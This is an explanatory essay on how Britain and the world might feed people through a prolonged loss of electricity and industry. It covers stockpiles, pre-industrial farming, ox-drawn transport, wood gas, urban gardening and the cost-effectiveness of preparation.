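Tim Lang's research opened a British debate centred on these weaknesses in early 2025. In *Just in Case*, a report to the National Preparedness Commission, Lang, Neumann and So (2025) argue that government policy pays too little attention to how the public would eat in a crisis. They want to balance just-in-time supply with a "just in case" principle, under which planners would take a clear position on who should store food and how much. They also propose a Food Resilience Committee for every area, a map of each community's food, and a national food policy that brings these together.

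Five days after publication, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would introduce the Food Security and Resilience Act that the report recommended. Baroness Hayman, a minister in the food department, replied that officials were reviewing the recommendations "with interest", but she did not promise a law. In March 2026, she defended the lack of national stockpiles by saying that the food supply chain was "equipped to deal with any potential disruption".

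There is a good case for keeping stocks low. Storage is expensive, and shoppers eventually pay for it. British households spent £148 billion on food in 2025, so a 1% increase in prices would cost them almost £1.5 billion a year, and the poorest would struggle most. Fresh food also cannot be stored for long. Just-in-time supply coped well with the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and several cyberattacks, largely because companies could quickly switch to other suppliers. A wheat reserve would have done little to help a supermarket whose ordering system had been hacked.

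However, those crises were not a test of "any potential disruption", because trucks and the grid worked throughout them. The minister's own department believes that a national power outage would quickly affect food supplies across the country and could cause shortages. It is also less confident than before that businesses could withstand shocks over the next five to ten years without government help.

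Cost is a weaker argument against a small grain reserve than against keeping more food in shops. If Britain spent as much per person on a reserve as Norway does, it would spend about £60 million a year, or 0.04% of what households spend on food. This would buy roughly a week of flour. The reserve could help if ships stopped arriving, but in a blackout the grain would be no use unless the mills could run.

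Lang made this argument at the National Farmers' Union conference in February 2026, warning that a long focus on efficiency had left British food supply unable to withstand growing shocks (Fruitnet (2026)). Farmers stand to gain from another of the report's proposals, which is to grow more food in Britain. That would reduce dependence on imports but do little in the first weeks of a blackout, because British milk, for example, also needs electricity and tanker trucks.

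The government has since moved closer to Lang's position on household stocks, but not on national ones. In September 2026, according to Footprint, the food secretary, Angela Eagle, advised people to keep several days' worth of food and water. The "Be Ready" campaign followed in October. The food ministry also expanded its team for supply disruptions from 6.5 full-time posts to 16.5, initially for a year.

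The National Audit Office lists the Finnish and Swedish measures as possible models for Britain, but it did not audit how well they work, and neither country has had to feed itself through a long national blackout. Their larger reserves therefore don't prove that Britain should copy them. Generators, priority access to fuel and offline payment are easier to justify because they are compatible with just-in-time supply. A supermarket chain could install a bigger diesel tank, for example, while keeping its stocks low and its deliveries frequent.

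## Which measures would matter if the loss lasted a year or more?

Tinned food, grain reserves and stored diesel would get people through weeks or months of an outage. If the outage lasted a year or more, they would have to keep growing food and bringing it to cities without new fertiliser, fuel or spare parts. Storing several years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and buying that much would raise prices for people who already struggle to eat.

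The main plan for this situation is *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, which Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues published in 2016. They assumed that the whole world loses industry indefinitely, that no electrical machine works at first, and that yields fall by about 60%, to pre-industrial levels. They concluded that farms could still grow 115% of the food people need.

The world produced about 3.8 billion tonnes of food a year, measured dry, and people need about 1.5 billion tonnes if they waste little. A 60% loss would leave:

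3.8 × 0.4 = 1.5 billion tonnes

That is almost exactly enough. The published 115% presumably comes from less rounded inputs, but either way there is enough food only if people eat nearly all the edible crops themselves, and even then there is little to spare.

| Measure | Estimated gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the crops now used for feed and fuel | About 70% more calories, at today's yields | Slaughtering herds and drying the meat |
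| Halve waste, from 35% of food to about 18% | About 27% more of each harvest reaches people | More labour for harvesting and drying |
| Plant more legumes, such as beans and peas | No calorie estimate | Less nitrogen than fertiliser provides |
| Turn all forests into cropland | Supply rises from 115% to 380% of need | Smoke, lost species and a huge amount of work |
| Fish from wind-powered ships | No estimate for a normal sky | Fish now provide only about 3% of people's food |

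The 115% already depends on the first two measures, so their gains can't be added to it. The 70% figure comes from a study cited by García Martínez and colleagues.

Governments could prepare now to divert biofuel crops to food. In the United States and many other countries, the law requires a set volume of biofuel even when the harvest is poor. García Martínez and colleagues suggest relaxing these rules when food prices are very high, so that the crops would act as a "virtual stock" of food. This would cost little and would also help after an ordinary bad harvest.

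Legumes would partly replace nitrogen fertiliser, because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air. Farmers could plant them beside other crops, as Native Americans did with maize and beans. Ash from wood in landfills would supply potassium but not much phosphorus.

Human waste could also help fertilize crops. A person excretes roughly 4 kg of nitrogen a year, so the waste of 8.3 billion people could provide up to 19 kg per hectare of cropland. That is more than twice what draft cattle would supply in the yield model by Moersdorf and colleagues, but people would have to compost the waste to kill germs and then haul it out of the cities.

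People could not fell the world's forests by hand in a year, so Cole and colleagues suggest killing trees by cutting a ring of bark from each trunk, then burning them once they are dry. They treat this as a last resort. If the cleared land were as productive as existing fields, raising supply from 115% to 130% of need would take about 13% more cropland, which would mean clearing less than 6% of the forest.

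Fishing adds much less than the plan's summary suggests. The only published figure is for a different disaster, in which smoke also darkens the sky. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) estimates that refitted ships could then catch at most 40% of people's food for about two and a half years. The catch would be that large because the sea surface would cool and nutrient-rich water would rise, feeding algae and then fish. This wouldn't happen under a normal sky, and slower boats might not match today's catch.

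### Farmers, ploughs and oxen

One farmer without machines can grow about four hectares of wheat, enough for 20 people, according to the 2017 paper. At that rate the world would need about 415 million farmers. It already has roughly 900 million farm workers, but they are mostly in Asia and Africa. The United States would need 17 million farmers and has fewer than three million farm workers, so most of the new farmers would be beginners. Nobody seems to have measured how much food beginners can grow by hand.

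The world has more than enough cattle to work its cropland, but ploughs could be scarce. At the pre-industrial rate of 7.4 hectares per animal, farmers would need about 230 million animals and, with two animals to a plough, more than 100 million ploughs. Some farmers in Asia and Africa already have one, and Cole and colleagues suggest making others from landfill iron or wood. If 100,000 workshops each made one plough a day, making 100 million would take almost three years. A million workshops could make them in a little over three months, which might be soon enough for the next planting.

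The team expected that animal-drawn harvesting machines, which would let one farmer feed many people, would probably not be common for several years, and the plan allows for this delay.

### Moving food instead of people

The global total also hides large differences between continents. Cole and colleagues estimated that North America could grow 5,500 kcal per person per day without industry, but Europe only 1,300 and Africa 1,800. They therefore considered moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, on wind-powered ships. They thought other food sources would probably make this unnecessary.

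The European figure depends on the assumption that yields there would fall to a seventh of today's level. Moersdorf and colleagues later estimated that European yields of four major crops would fall by about 44% in the long run. On that estimate, Europe could grow about 5,100 kcal per person, and nobody would need to leave. Africa would still be short, at about 1,700 kcal, because its yields are already close to pre-industrial ones.

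Sending grain to Africa would be easier than moving 160 million people. Raising the intake of 1.5 billion people from 1,700 to 2,100 kcal a day would take about 63 million tonnes of grain a year. If the world's merchant ships had sails and moved at half their present speed, carrying this grain 12,000 km would use about 3% of their capacity. But people would first have to fit the sails, and then load and unload the grain without powered cranes.

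On land, Denkenberger and colleagues propose using cattle to pull cars with their engines removed. Each car could carry about 800 kg and travel about 22 km a day. A city of one million people would need about 600 tonnes of grain a day. If the grain came from 300 km away, each round trip would take four weeks, and the city would need about 21,000 carts. A city that size has enough cars, but finding 21,000 trained oxen would be much harder. Railcars roll more easily than cars, so cattle could pull much heavier loads along any clear railway line.

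All of this needs coordination, but the plan leaves economics and politics for later work. According to the plan, people would also need the instructions before communications failed.

### Foods that need working factories

Most research on resilient foods concerns disasters such as nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, but some factories might still run. In a blackout, factories don't run but crops still get normal sunlight.

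Some of the most productive resilient foods would therefore be little use. Bacteria that feed on natural gas need a steady gas supply and industrial equipment. Turning wood into sugar takes enzymes that factories would have to make in bulk. Moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, also proposed for when sunlight is blocked, would have no purpose in a normal climate.

Simpler foods could still help. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest seaweed, and protein that small communities could press from leaves. By the 2017 paper's estimate, pressing yields about 5% of the leaves' dry weight as food. A full diet would therefore take around 10 kg of dry leaves per person each day, so leaf protein would be a supplement. Growing mushrooms on logs would be even more laborious, since a person drilling the holes by hand could feed only about 1.4 people, compared with 20 for the wheat farmer.

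*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) describes a scenario in which every crop in the United States dies at once and trade stops, but power stations and factories are undamaged. The country's food stocks would last 21 to 22 months if this happened in September, just before the maize and soybean harvest, and almost 70 months if it happened in December.

These estimates hold only if everyone eats an average of 2,100 kcal a day, consumers cut waste from 33% to 13%, and nobody uses edible crops for feed or fuel. Stored crops make up about 90% of the September total.

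The country would use this time to build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas. Feeding everyone this way would take about 16% of US natural gas production, 6% of US electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

A long blackout would start with the same stocks, and farmers would still harvest something each year. That would give the country time to adapt, but only if it could move and mill the grain.

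### Fuel from wood

Wood could provide some of the missing fuel. Wood heated with too little air to burn completely gives off carbon monoxide, hydrogen and methane, which can fuel a petrol engine. Cars in Sweden ran on this gas mixture during the Second World War.

Williams, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes*, tested whether an ordinary car could generate electricity and chip its own fuel. They raised the back of a 2004 Ford Falcon, removed the rear wheels and connected one hub first to a woodchipper and then to a generator, which produced a steady 20 kilowatts.

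In the chipping test, 0.03 litres of petrol containing about 0.96 megajoules of energy produced 700 g of chips. Turned into gas, these would provide about 3.5 megajoules:

3.5 ÷ 0.96 = about 3.7

The gas would therefore contain 3.7 times the energy used for chipping. This figure comes from a single log, and a knot in it jammed the chipper and stalled the engine. The team tested most parts of the system but not the whole, because the car ran on petrol throughout and they did not turn the chips into gas.

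One estimate is that about 13 million cars fitted with wood gasifiers could replace the electricity that the world uses for water and sanitation, which is 4% of all demand. There are enough old cars, but probably slightly too few woodchippers, and engine oil could run out within months unless people salvaged it from other vehicles. Building the gasifiers would take about 210 days, and cities would need another source of safe water long before then.

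Milling flour would take far fewer cars. A city of one million people would need 400 tonnes of flour a day for two-thirds of its calories, and milling that much takes about 54,000 kilowatt-hours. If each car ran for 120 hours a week, as the study assumes, about 160 cars could generate that electricity, and another 60 could chip the wood. If the engines turned a fifth of the gas energy into electricity, the generators would use nearly 200 tonnes of chips a day. That is about half the weight of the flour, so it would be best to have the mill near a forest.

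Tractors may be an even better use for wood gas. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research that found wood gas could extend the world's diesel reserves by up to 290%. If farms received nearly all of the diesel, their supply might then last about five years instead of 1.3. Yields would still fall, but far fewer people would have to learn to plough with oxen.

### Growing food in and around cities

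Growing food closer to the people who eat it would also save fuel. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, studied Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 91,800 people, which is close to the global median for a city. They used aerial images to measure open ground at 96 homes and in a sample of the city's parks, school fields and other green spaces. From this they estimated that people could grow food on 730 hectares across the city.

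Peas were the best garden crop, needing 292 square metres to supply one person's energy and protein for a year. If residents planted three-quarters of the open ground, they could feed about 18,750 people, or 20.4% of the city.

Farms just outside the city could feed everyone else by growing 1,140 hectares of potatoes, or 156 square metres per person. Another 110 hectares of canola would provide about 134,000 litres of biodiesel for the farm machines, if the city had somewhere to refine it. Together, the crops would take up 1,250 hectares, equal to a square with sides of about 3.5 km.

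However, Boyd and Wilson considered a collapse of trade, not a blackout. They assumed that electricity and piped water would continue, and that fertiliser, pesticides and good seed would keep yields at today's levels. If yields fell by 45%, gardens would feed only about 11% of the city, and the potatoes would need 2,300 hectares.

Watering the gardens could be the bigger problem in a dry summer. Crops may need five litres per square metre each day, which comes to about 27 million litres a day, or 300 litres for each resident. A city whose pumps had failed could not supply nearly that much. New Zealand's climate is fairly wet, so Palmerston North would need this much only some of the time.

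Larger cities would need land much further away. New York's 8.4 million people would need about 131,000 hectares of potatoes, roughly 1.7 times the city's land area. Gardens could supply fresh vegetables, which are hard to transport without refrigeration, but most big cities would still need trucks, trains or carts to bring in food.

### What is it worth spending on preparation?

Preventing the loss would be better than adapting to it, but Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion. Their 2021 analysis examines a backup plan that would cost $30–50 million for the whole world. That would pay for research, instructions, government planning and a shortwave radio network, but not for the ploughs or the food. With 10 large stations and 4,000 small receivers, about 80% of people would live within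 a day's walk of a radio message.

The team used a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from a range and combines them. They ran it with two sets of inputs. One came mainly from Denkenberger and the conference poll, and the other from Anders Sandberg, one of the other researchers. These are the averages for a worldwide loss of industry:

| Input | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
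|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years that the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough estimate of the benefit:

0.3% × 25 × 16% × 40% = 0.48% of humanity's long-term potential

0.09% × 20 × 7% × 3% = 0.004%

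Per dollar, the first estimate is about 200 times the second. The two differ most in how much of the harm they assume the preparation would prevent, and neither figure is based on a trial. Denkenberger and colleagues also counted smaller disasters that disable a tenth of industry.

They then compared preparation with research on AI safety, which they chose because they regarded advanced AI as the greatest risk to humanity's future. With either set of inputs, they were at least 99% confident that the next dollar would do more good spent on preparing for a loss of industry than on AI safety. For the last dollar of the $30–50 million, they were 88% confident with the first set and only about 50% confident with Sandberg's.

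The 99% figure depends heavily on how little money the field had received. The team assumed that doubling the total spent halves the good done by the next dollar, and they put that total at under $100,000. If it were now $3 million, the next dollar would do only a thirtieth as much good. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which works on this kind of preparation, so he was not a neutral judge.

The team found that four to seven inputs would all have to take pessimistic values before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. Those pessimistic values came from the same experts' ranges, so this finding does not show that the result is reliable.

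The comparison with AI safety is also out of date. In 2021, the team described existing AI as able to do only specific tasks, and assumed that AI safety would receive $3 billion. By late 2026, general-purpose models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were doing a growing share of AI research. Advanced AI now looks much closer than it did in 2021, which strengthens the case for safety work. It could also make a loss of infrastructure more likely, for example through cyberattacks, which may strengthen the case for preparation too. The old percentages are therefore not a sound basis for choosing which of the two should get additional money now.

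Preparation is still far below the proposed scale. ALLFED halved its budget and reduced its staff in 2025 after a major funder cut its support. Some useful steps would cost very little, such as collecting instructions for making hand tools and giving them to governments and radio operators. Researchers could also ask a few hundred office workers to farm with oxen for a season and measure how much they grow.
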